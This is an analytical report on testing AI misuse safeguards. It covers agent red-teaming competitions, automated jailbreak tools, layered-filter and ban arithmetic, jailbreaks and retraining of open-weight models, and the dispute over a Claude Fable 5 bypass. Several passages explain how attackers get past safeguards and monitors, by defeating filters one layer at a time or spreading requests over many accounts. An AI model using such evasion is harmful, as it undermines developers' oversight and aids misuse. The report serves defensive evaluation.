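In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK institute ran a month-long public competition to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* covers 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as a shopping assistant that must not buy a gun for a user it knows is 14. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly, and participants produced every kind of forbidden behavior they were asked to. An automated judge graded the attempts first, and experts from the UK and US institutes reviewed appeals, so the grading was closer to independent than in Anthropic's campaigns.

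The headline success rate in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) is 12.7%, but only part of that figure concerns misuse. Indirect attacks by a third party succeeded 27.1% of the time. Direct attacks by the user succeeded 5.7% of the time, or 4.2% when the goal was a forbidden action. The competition's organizers calculated the headline rate by dividing successes by user sessions. Dividing the 62,000 successes by the 1.8 million attempts would give 3.4%.

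More capable models were only slightly more resistant to attacks from the competition. When the UK institute compared models' resistance with their scores on a science benchmark, the scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance.

The organizers turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the competition. Most agents broke most of their rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on the less resistant ones too, so a red team that concentrates on the most resistant system can produce useful tests for the others.

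Gray Swan ran a later competition on indirect attacks only. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. These figures measure the hijacking of an innocent user's agent, not misuse, but one finding is relevant to any red-team exercise. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts until the competition ended. A red team that plans to stop only when discoveries become rare may therefore continue for a very long time, and a raw count of discoveries mostly reflects how long people looked.

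### Red teaming run by AI

An AI model can also act as the attacker. Microsoft's red team built a toolkit for this called PyRIT, which generates variations on a request, holds conversations with the target and scores the results. Bullwinkel and colleagues say PyRIT let them move from fully manual testing to testing that people direct and programs carry out. It also lets them repeat an attack many times.

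Automated tools can find jailbreaks that a large group of human testers misses. When Anthropic tested its second-to-last design, participants in the bounty program found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the program did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer that relies only on human testers may therefore overestimate its system's resistance.

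Automation may save little money, because public competitions are already cheap. The 2025 agent competition had a prize pool of $171,800, or less than 10 cents per attempt, not counting computation and staff. Automation mainly makes the test easier to repeat. A developer that updates its safeguards every day can rerun a program overnight, but it can't hold a month-long competition after each update.

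A program can try thousands of attack variations in many languages, but people still have to decide which harms matter and which parts of the system to attack. FAR.AI's comparison of random and expert-guided attacks suggests that a search does much better when an expert narrows it. Grading the responses also remains a bottleneck. Bullwinkel and colleagues find AI judges adequate for simple tasks, such as recognizing hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team relies on subject experts.

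Developers now tend to combine these methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, has separate sections on Gray Swan's automated attacker, a public bounty, outside red-teamers, and internal testing by people and programs. As attackers automate more of their work, hours of human effort become a worse measure of a system's resistance. A person supervising a thousand automated conversations can make far more attempts in seven hours than a person typing each prompt, so a useful log also has to include computation and the number of requests.

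### Criticisms, and what practitioners reply

Feffer and colleagues criticized the field in 2024 for having no agreed scope, structure or criteria for red teaming, and Majumdar and colleagues repeat the criticism. Results from different exercises therefore can't be compared, and some exercises may be more for show than for safety. Wang and colleagues give an example of how a score can mislead. A red team that makes one successful attack and stops will report a 100% failure rate, but if it also makes 99 attacks that don't work, it will report 1% for the same system.

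By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues, describing this work, say that red teaming is not benchmarking. The team records each finding in a standard form that names the system, attacker, techniques, weakness and impact, so findings can be compared, though success rates can't. This is a good argument for using red teaming to find faults, but it doesn't support a developer that cites an unstructured exercise as proof of resistance. Bullwinkel and colleagues list standardization as an open question.

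Wang and colleagues also think too many papers test models against abstract ideas of bias or ethics instead of the safety rules of an actual product. Other papers assume an attacker who sends a single message, or who can send unlimited openly malicious requests without the developer noticing. They want researchers to state how their testers and test environment differ from real attackers and real conditions.

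Microsoft's practice is close to this advice in that its team starts from the harm a product could do and works backwards to the attacks that might cause it. But the team also tests for gender stereotypes and for harm to users in distress, and Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user gets it by accident. Wang and colleagues' priorities are right for misuse, but accidental harm needs its own requirement and tests.

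The strongest criticism is that red teams attack models and neglect systems. Majumdar and colleagues want red-teamers to question a project at every stage from first idea to retirement, including whether it needs AI at all. They say AI companies mostly test what they have already built. Sinha and colleagues propose merging AI red teams with those in computer security, which already have rules of engagement and methods for modeling attackers. Opponents reply that AI differs so much from other software that computer security could impose the wrong structure on it.

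Microsoft's cases show that system-level red teaming is practical. In one operation, the team combined weaknesses in a model and the software around it to extract private user data. In another, it found a flaw outside the model, an outdated component in an AI video service. The best-known misuse exercises, however, leave out much of the system. Anthropic did not update the classifiers during its public challenge, and the agent competitions used simulated tools. None of their published results shows how long an attacker could continue despite identity checks, linked monitoring of accounts and repeated bans.

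## How are the parts of a system tested together?

A developer can test an AI system's refusals, filters and account checks separately and still not know how hard the whole system is to misuse. Two good filters may miss the same attacks, and a fault in the software that connects them can make both ineffective. Testers therefore attack the whole system using the same access a customer would have. They also switch parts of it off, because a failed attack on the whole system doesn't show which safeguard stopped it.

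### Why good parts don't add up

Suppose a system has an input filter and an output filter, and each misses 10% of attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the input filter. How many of those also get past the output filter depends on whether the two make the same mistakes:

share that gets past both = share the input filter misses × share of those that the output filter also misses

If an input filter and an output filter each miss 10% of 1,000 attacks, the input filter lets 100 through. If the filters' misses are independent, the output filter misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of all attacks get through. If both filters miss the same attacks, all 100 get through, or 10% of the total. The output filter then adds no protection, although it looks as good as the input filter when tested alone.

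Misses tend to coincide when they have a common cause. A developer may train both filters on the same examples or build both from the same model. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 attacks are in a language that neither filter handles well. Each filter misses all 80, plus 20 of the other 920. Even if the misses among the 920 are independent, about 80 attacks get past both filters, which is eight times as many as the 1% figure suggests. Wang and colleagues want testers to examine each safeguard alone as well as in realistic conditions, since a strong safeguard may hide a weakness in another. They warn that adding a classifier to a model's refusals may bring no benefit if both catch the same harms or miss the same ones.

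Two filters that miss different attacks catch more together than two that miss the same ones, but they also block more harmless requests. If each filter blocks 1% of harmless requests, the pair blocks nearly 2% when their errors are independent and 1% when they block the same requests.

The multiplication is also valid only if the attacker doesn't adapt. Researchers have defeated layered safeguards by getting past one layer at a time, which is easier if the system reveals which layer blocked a request. Suppose one in 100 variations of a request gets past each filter, and the filters err independently. An attacker who learns only that a request failed would need about 10,000 tries on average to find a variation that passes both. An attacker who could find a way past each filter separately and combine the two might need about 200. Testers should therefore check what the system reveals to the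 user when it blocks a request.

Some faults lie between the parts, like the one in Anthropic's prototype that let text reach the user after a filter had flagged it.

### Component tests and end-to-end tests

A component test gives attacks directly to one safeguard and counts its errors. An end-to-end test sends the attacks through the finished product, from a customer's account, and grades the responses. Only an end-to-end test can verify the running requirement, which limits what a novice can get from the hosted system. Component tests help explain the result and show the developer what to repair.

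A component test is misleading if its attacks differ from those that reach the component in the real system. In the example with the unfamiliar language, the output filter misses 10% of all attacks but about 80% of those that get past the input filter, which are the only ones it has to stop in the real system. A tester can measure how much the filters' misses overlap by running both filters on every attack, including those the input filter blocks, and recording both results.

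Testers can also remove one safeguard at a time. A system with refusals, an input filter and an output filter has eight possible combinations, but five are usually enough: all three on, all three off, and each one off by itself. If the attack success rate stays the same without the input filter, that filter adds nothing against the attacks tested, though it may help against others.

Testing a system with and without a filter isolates the filter's effect only if nothing else changes. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested a Chinese open-weight model on its developer's service with the provider's filter on, and on another company's servers without that filter. The model reasoned before answering only on the developer's service, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the filter from the effect of the reasoning.

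Testers also need to state which safeguards were on. The scores on FAR.AI's leaderboard include the effect of filters, but the jailbreak scores in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card don't, so they shouldn't be compared. Testers also need to report whether the developer exempted their accounts from bans and what they could see, because someone who can see a classifier's scores will usually find a weakness sooner than a customer who can't.

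### Scoring blocks, fallbacks and bans

A block counts as a failed attack only if the attacker got nothing useful before it, so testers should grade any text that reached the user before the filter acted. They should also record whether the account could keep sending requests after the block, since an attacker who can try again immediately is delayed by only a few seconds.

Some systems pass a suspicious request to a weaker model instead of blocking it, as Anthropic does with many biology questions to Claude Fable 5. Counting every such answer as a block would overstate the system's resistance to misuse, because the weaker model may still help, while counting every one as a successful attack would understate it. Under the running requirement, testers avoid both errors by grading the answer itself, whichever model wrote it. A biologist with a harmless question may also get a worse answer because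 the question went to an older, weaker model, and a false-positive test that counts only refusals won't detect this.

A delayed ban is harder to score because the attacker may collect many answers before it takes effect. A rough estimate for one account is:

requests before a ban = 1/d + q × D

Here d is the chance that monitoring flags any one harmful request, q is the number of requests the attacker makes a day, and D is the number of days between the flag and the ban. For illustration, suppose monitoring flags 5% of harmful requests, the attacker makes three a day, and the ban follows a two-day review. The attacker can make about 26 requests from each account.

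The attacker in the earlier example needed 300 requests, which would require 12 accounts and result in 11 bans. Making the requests takes 100 days. To push the total past six months, each ban would have to delay the attacker by more than a week, for example by forcing them to find a new identity. If the developer took 30 days to act instead of two, the attacker could make 110 requests per account and would face only two bans, so each ban would have to delay them by about 40 days.

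A published detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the delay before a ban and the time an attacker needs to return.

### Results with and without safeguards

FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) argues that developers should publish both what a model can do without safeguards and what an attacker can get from it once safeguards are added. A protected model that gives no harmful help may lack the dangerous knowledge, or it may have it and withhold it. A new jailbreak would matter far more if the model has the knowledge. The developer also needs to know whether it does to decide how carefully to guard the model's parameters.

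FAR.AI illustrated the argument with four models that are now old. Without access to unprotected versions, it estimated their knowledge from chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger safety filters. It then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied:

| Model | Correct answers to the harmless questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
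| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The last three models had similar compliance rates, but o1 had a higher knowledge score, so its safety depended much more on its refusals. FAR.AI concluded that o1 appeared safe to offer as a hosted service, provided OpenAI kept the model's parameters secure. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* acknowledges that the thresholds behind that conclusion, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, were arbitrary. The example therefore shows how to combine the two measurements, but not where to set the thresholds.

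At the time, OpenAI had published results for both protected and unprotected versions of o1. Anthropic had published results only for versions of its models that rarely refuse, and Google only for the protected Gemini 1.5. DeepSeek had published no safety evaluation of R1. Outsiders can't easily fill such gaps for a hosted model because they need the developer to give them an unprotected version.

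### Harm that builds up over time

Wang and colleagues argue that refusing every harmful request is critical only where a single answer could do severe damage. Much misuse requires the system's cooperation over many exchanges, so a developer that looks beyond the latest message has more chances to notice it. They recommend classifying the whole record of a conversation and an agent's actions, and separately monitoring each user for patterns such as repeated harmful requests. If a few users make most of the harmful requests, banning them prevents much of the harm, even if the developer reviews the requests after the system has answered.

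Account monitoring can use evidence that is too weak to justify blocking any one request. Suppose a classifier flags 10% of an attacker's disguised requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. The attacker makes 90 requests a month, and a busy biologist makes 1,000. If one flag triggered a review, the developer would review 63% of such biologists every month. If a review required five flags in a month, the developer would catch 95% of such attackers and review fewer than 0.5% of the biologists.

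But if the attacker spreads the 90 requests evenly over five accounts, and the developer can't tell that the accounts belong together, the chance that any of them reaches five flags is only 13%. The calculation also assumes that flags are independent, but a biologist who studies a dangerous virus would trigger far more flags than average.

Testers can evaluate account monitoring by hiding simulated projects, split over several accounts, in ordinary traffic. They then record how many of the projects the monitoring detected and how much of each was complete when it was detected. Wang and colleagues note that long interactions of this kind take time, many attempts and potentially a lot of money to construct. They also propose red teaming the monitor itself by asking testers to finish a harmful task without triggering it, so a tester who gets an answer but loses the account has at least partly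 failed.

Testers use simulated environments to test agents on long tasks. NIST and the UK's AI Security Institute had Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5. These figures measure capability, but testers could use the same network to evaluate safeguards by recording the step at which monitoring stops the agent, since detecting an attack at step 31 is too late to be of much use.

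A monitor's errors on different steps of an attack can also be dependent. A monitor with a 10% chance of flagging each step would catch 97% of 32-step attacks if its errors were independent, but one that misclassifies the attack as routine maintenance at step 1 will probably do the same at step 20. Testers therefore have to run whole tasks instead of calculating the detection rate from single steps. Test environments can also differ from real ones, and Wang and colleagues ask testers to report an estimate of the gap when the test environment is much simpler.

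Even a thorough test of one company's system misses an attacker who divides the work among several companies' systems. Each system may receive only innocent requests, and no developer can monitor accounts on a competitor's service.

### When the filters and bans disappear

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the only protections left are those in the model itself, mainly its trained refusals and any gaps in its knowledge.

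FAR.AI tested whether two recent Chinese models refuse harmful requests. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request made openly. Under three simple attacks, it gave harmful help 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. The attacks took 15 minutes to two and a half hours of work, and one was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model that worked unchanged. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

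The result for Kimi K3.1 Pro was similar. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that it complied with 0.3% of harmful requests made openly, but with up to 99.4% when they used one fixed attack. By contrast, the two best-defended hosted systems on FAR.AI's leaderboard withstood every attack in that test.

If a developer had published only the responses to open requests, both models would have looked almost perfectly safe. FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own service, so the figures reflect any filters DeepSeek was running there. Another company that hosts the model can add its own filters and account checks. It would then make sense to test that company's product end to end, but the result would apply only to people who use that product.

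The running requirement doesn't fit an open-weight release because it assumes that the attacker uses customer accounts. A more suitable requirement would limit what an attacker can do with a downloaded copy after spending a stated amount on changing it. Testers would check this by retraining the model as an attacker might.

### How long refusals survive retraining

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a standard test of tamper resistance, which is how well a model's safeguards survive changes to its parameters or internal activity. They tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. For each pair of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result, because an attacker who failed with one setting would try another.

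A retrained model may comply with every request but no longer be able to help. When the search maximized only harmful answers, one model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted only results in which the model kept at least 90% of its original score.

Tampering worked on every model. Harmfulness scores ranged from 0 to 1, based on how fully, specifically and convincingly the model answered, and each model's highest score was above 0.74. Most of the models had at most 8 billion parameters, but two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, scored 0.86 and 0.93 in a smaller trial. Retraining for harmless purposes also weakened refusals, so a company that adapts an open-weight model for its own product needs to test it again.

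Special training to resist tampering helped little. One defense lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 18% on knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 45% for the undefended version. Defenses did better against a deliberately weak attack, limited to 64 training steps (parameter updates) with only 2% harmful examples. In the best case, a defense reduced harmfulness after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, the same defenses left harmfulness at 0.82 or higher.

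This may explain why such defenses often look better in published claims than in outside tests. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that researchers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best defenses withstand only several hundred when others test them. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, add that defenses built to survive retraining can fail against attacks that involve no retraining.

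### OpenAI's worst-case test

If refusals don't last, the amount of harm depends on what the model can do without them. OpenAI tried to measure this before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise, relevant training data and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars. The attacker could do substantial extra training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

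Extra training brought the refusal rate close to 0% and preserved the model's general ability. Wallace and colleagues then tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in two fields. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. On outside tests by SecureBio, the two performed about equally on average. In cybersecurity, the retrained model scored below o3 on every test, and no model completed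 any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The cybersecurity training made little difference, partly because the original model had never refused those tasks. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field. This is fairly good evidence, because few attackers had training methods as good as OpenAI's. But Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data were limited and their agent tools simple, and that further training on general text might have restored knowledge they had filtered out. The downloaded copies also stay the same while attackers' methods improve, so a budget that was too small in 2025 may be enough later.

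OpenAI also assessed how much the release would add to what other open-weight models could already do. On most biology tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the same level. Wallace and colleagues warn that each release in a series can add little by this measure while the series as a whole raises the total risk a great deal.

Recent figures from Moonshot, the company that makes Kimi, show how this could happen. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, up from 33.3% for the previous Kimi model. The release still added nothing by comparison with a rival open model from DeepSeek, which solved 85.7% when Moonshot tested it.

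### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Some developers remove dangerous material from the training data, because a model can't output what it never learned. The results so far depend on how much they remove and what kind of ability they want to prevent.

OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss. This seems to have made little difference, since the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut this way. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro. The released model solved 81% of the exploitation tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts. It failed twice as often but could still do most of the tasks, perhaps because finding software flaws relies heavily on general programming skill.

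In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on data filtered to remove material about biological threats. A program searched every document for terms related to these threats. The strictest version of the filter removed every document with two or more such terms, about 8% of the main training set. In another version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

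The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the filtered models on relevant text. The models still did poorly on questions about biological threats after up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much retraining as the defenses added after training could withstand.

| Test | Retraining tried | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, 21 models | Nine attacks, 40 settings for each attack on each model | No model's refusals |
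| Hossain and colleagues, two defenses on three models | At most 64 steps, with 2% harmful examples | Some resistance, varying widely by model |
| Wallace and colleagues, gpt-oss | An assumed budget of seven figures in US dollars | Almost no refusals, but capability stayed below o3 overall |
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtered models | Up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens | Ignorance of the filtered biology |

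An attacker with the budget OpenAI assumed could train for far longer than O'Brien and colleagues did. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so their 300 million tokens would take one modern data-center processor less than a day, though finding that much relevant text is harder. O'Brien and colleagues also tested their own defense, and their models were small. Larger models might be able to infer some of the missing facts from their other training data.

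Filtering can also fail without any retraining. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. A different safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, gave some protection against this, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied information. A test of an open-weight model should therefore let the attacker connect a search tool to the retrained copy.

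## How serious is a successful bypass?

The UK's AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so finding another bypass isn't surprising in itself. Developers and governments need to know how much harm it makes possible. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government strongly disagreed about how much harm one bypass made possible, and Claude Fable 5 was offline worldwide for almost three weeks.

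### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and only a small group of cyber defense partners received it. Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

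Another report, from researchers at Amazon, led the US government to apply export controls to both models on June 12, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

*US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Stokel-Walker that this full shutdown was the government's real goal and that export controls were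 just the legal tool available. Dozens of cybersecurity experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, because they also slowed people trying to find and fix flaws before attackers did.

On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. These organizations operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new safety classifier to block the behavior in Amazon's report. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

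### What the bypass showed

WIRED reported in June 2026 that officials were concerned about access to the underlying model's cyber abilities and wanted bypasses ruled out. The concern was reasonable. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 has the same abilities, so an ordinary customer who got past all its safeguards could use them. A bypass became known within three days of the launch, and officials couldn't know at first how much further it would go. But no developer could have met the demand to rule out bypasses. Anthropic had written at the launch that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

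Anthropic argued that the bypass had given attackers nothing new. In its tests, weaker models including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit.

This is good evidence about those outputs but weaker evidence about the technique. Withdrawing Fable 5 couldn't keep the outputs from a foreign attacker, who could get them from the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. But the Amazon researchers may have reached the limit of what the technique could unlock, or they may have tried it only on easy problems. A tester could find out which by applying it to flaws that weaker models can't find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but the comparison it published covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it ran the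 comparison, which matters because a model finds a flaw more easily when it has been pointed to the right code.

Anthropic adds that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the update and agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is summarizing CAISI's view and doesn't give its methods or figures. Amazon had bypassed the original safeguards, so "extraordinarily strong" can't mean that nobody can bypass them. Fable 5 later held up in the test that *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes.

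The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts got through and attempts were independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. More importantly, the 99% figure applies to one known, static attack, so it is poor evidence of how well the classifier would block a variation designed to avoid it.

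### The safety margin

Cybersecurity is a hard subject for a filter because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four kinds of request:

- **Prohibited use** helps attackers far more than defenders. Examples are ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems. The classifiers should block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use** includes developing exploits and breaking into a network to test it. Security professionals do this every day with permission, but Fable 5 blocks it because Anthropic can't yet reliably limit it to them.
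- **Low-risk dual use** leans toward defense, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Fable 5 allows many of these requests and blocks a large fraction.
- **Benign use** includes debugging, installing patches and asking about historical vulnerabilities. When the classifiers block a request of this kind, it is probably a false positive.

Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls these requests the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

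A margin weakens jailbreaks, as a hypothetical scoring system shows. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 (harmless) to 100 (dangerous), and a jailbreak disguises requests, lowering any score by 30 points. If the classifier blocks everything from 50 up, a request that would normally score 70 gets through with a 40. If it blocks everything from 20 up, it still catches that request. The jailbreak now unlocks only requests that would normally score between 20 and 50, all of which the looser setting would have allowed without a jailbreak. But a jailbreak that lowers scores by 60 points would get the same request past the stricter setting too. A margin also does little against an attacker who splits a project into requests that each look ordinary.

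The stricter setting also blocks every harmless request that scores between 20 and 50. Users had complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive even before the suspension, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It gives no false-positive rate to compare with the 99%, so outsiders can't judge whether the repair justifies blocking more harmless requests.

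Fable 5 notifies the user when a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8, so a programmer whose harmless question is flagged usually gets a weaker answer instead of none. That could still be a serious loss for someone defending a large piece of software. Stokel-Walker reports that Mozilla used an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to identify 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in one version of Firefox. Earlier work with Opus 4.6 had helped uncover 22 security-sensitive bugs in another version, though the two searches weren't a controlled comparison.

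Anthropic treats finding a vulnerability as low-risk if other models or tools can already find it, and high-risk if they can't. This boundary is especially difficult to apply because a request to look for flaws in code may be identical in both cases, and nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until something has found it. The classifier that checks outputs has more information, but it would still need to estimate what other companies' models can do, which changes every few months.

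### Minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic uses the safety margin to sort jailbreaks into three kinds. A minor jailbreak gets the model to comply with requests inside the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones beyond it, but doesn't unlock the core harmful behavior the safeguards exist to prevent. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behavior. A universal jailbreak, the most serious kind, unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviors. As of June 30, Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 minor and knew of no universal one.

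Anthropic's classification of the Amazon bypass as minor is open to question. The technique produced code demonstrating an exploit, and a few days later Anthropic published a list that puts exploit development under high-risk dual use. Anthropic also states that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. It can reply that a demonstration isn't a working weapon and that its definition of "minor" allows some ambiguous behavior. But the main argument for calling the bypass minor is that weaker models could do the same, and that doesn't affect which side of the classifier's boundary the request was on.

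The three kinds therefore combine several questions. For example, a technique could work on hundreds of trivial tasks, or on a single task that no other tool can do. Anthropic's next proposal separates these questions.

### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft framework for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the framework as a way for companies and governments to discuss the risks. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (none, or "Informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

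A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What gets a low score | What gets a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many different targets, tasks or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of attack |
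| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A trusted person found it after months of work and kept it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain, the first axis, concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization, the third, concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that takes weeks of expert prompting could produce an attack that a beginner could run, or the reverse.

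The grader adds the four scores to get an initial level. Adding them makes sense if each score is roughly logarithmic, as the widening steps between levels suggest. Suppose the added danger is the product of the four quantities:

danger = gain × breadth × ease × availability

Then:

log(danger) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(availability)

This reading also explains the draft's special rule that the grader should stop and rate a jailbreak CJS-0 if capability gain scores zero. When the gain is zero, the product is zero however easy or public the technique is, but a sum of scores could still be high.

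If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon bypass would be CJS-0 under this rule. The CJS scale rates how serious a bypass is, but the running requirement tests whether the safeguards work, so the same jailbreak could still count against a system in that test. The test compares each answer with the unprotected model's answer and ignores what other tools can do.

The grader may raise the initial level but can't lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it if an output is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, if no repair is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other known weaknesses. Allowing only increases is sensible for a developer with a commercial reason to choose the lower of two levels. The grader still has discretion, however, because somebody has to choose the four scores, and a zero for capability gain is enough to determine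 the initial level.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of Java programs use to keep logs. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let an attacker run their own code on somebody else's server, often just by getting the server to log a particular piece of text.

In two of Anthropic's three imagined cases, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and the model discovers the Log4Shell flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it then, so the capability gain is high and the jailbreak is serious. In the third case, a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

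The scale needs a way to raise a jailbreak's level. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, so a jailbreak that worked only for finding Log4Shell would score zero there, even though that flaw affected systems all over the world. The draft therefore allows a higher level for a new, critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, however narrow or unreliable the technique.

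Scores can also rise over time. A technique scores zero for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it secret, but gets the full score once somebody posts it online. A CJS level therefore needs a date, and a developer should rescore the jailbreak before relying on an old level.

### CVSS and the Frontier Model Forum's framework

Software security already has a shared way to rate flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams maintains. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's proposal as explicitly modeled on it. The two scales use the same names for their five levels, but they work differently:

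| | CVSS | Draft CJS scale |
|---|---|---|
| What it rates | A flaw in software | A technique for getting past an AI system's safeguards |
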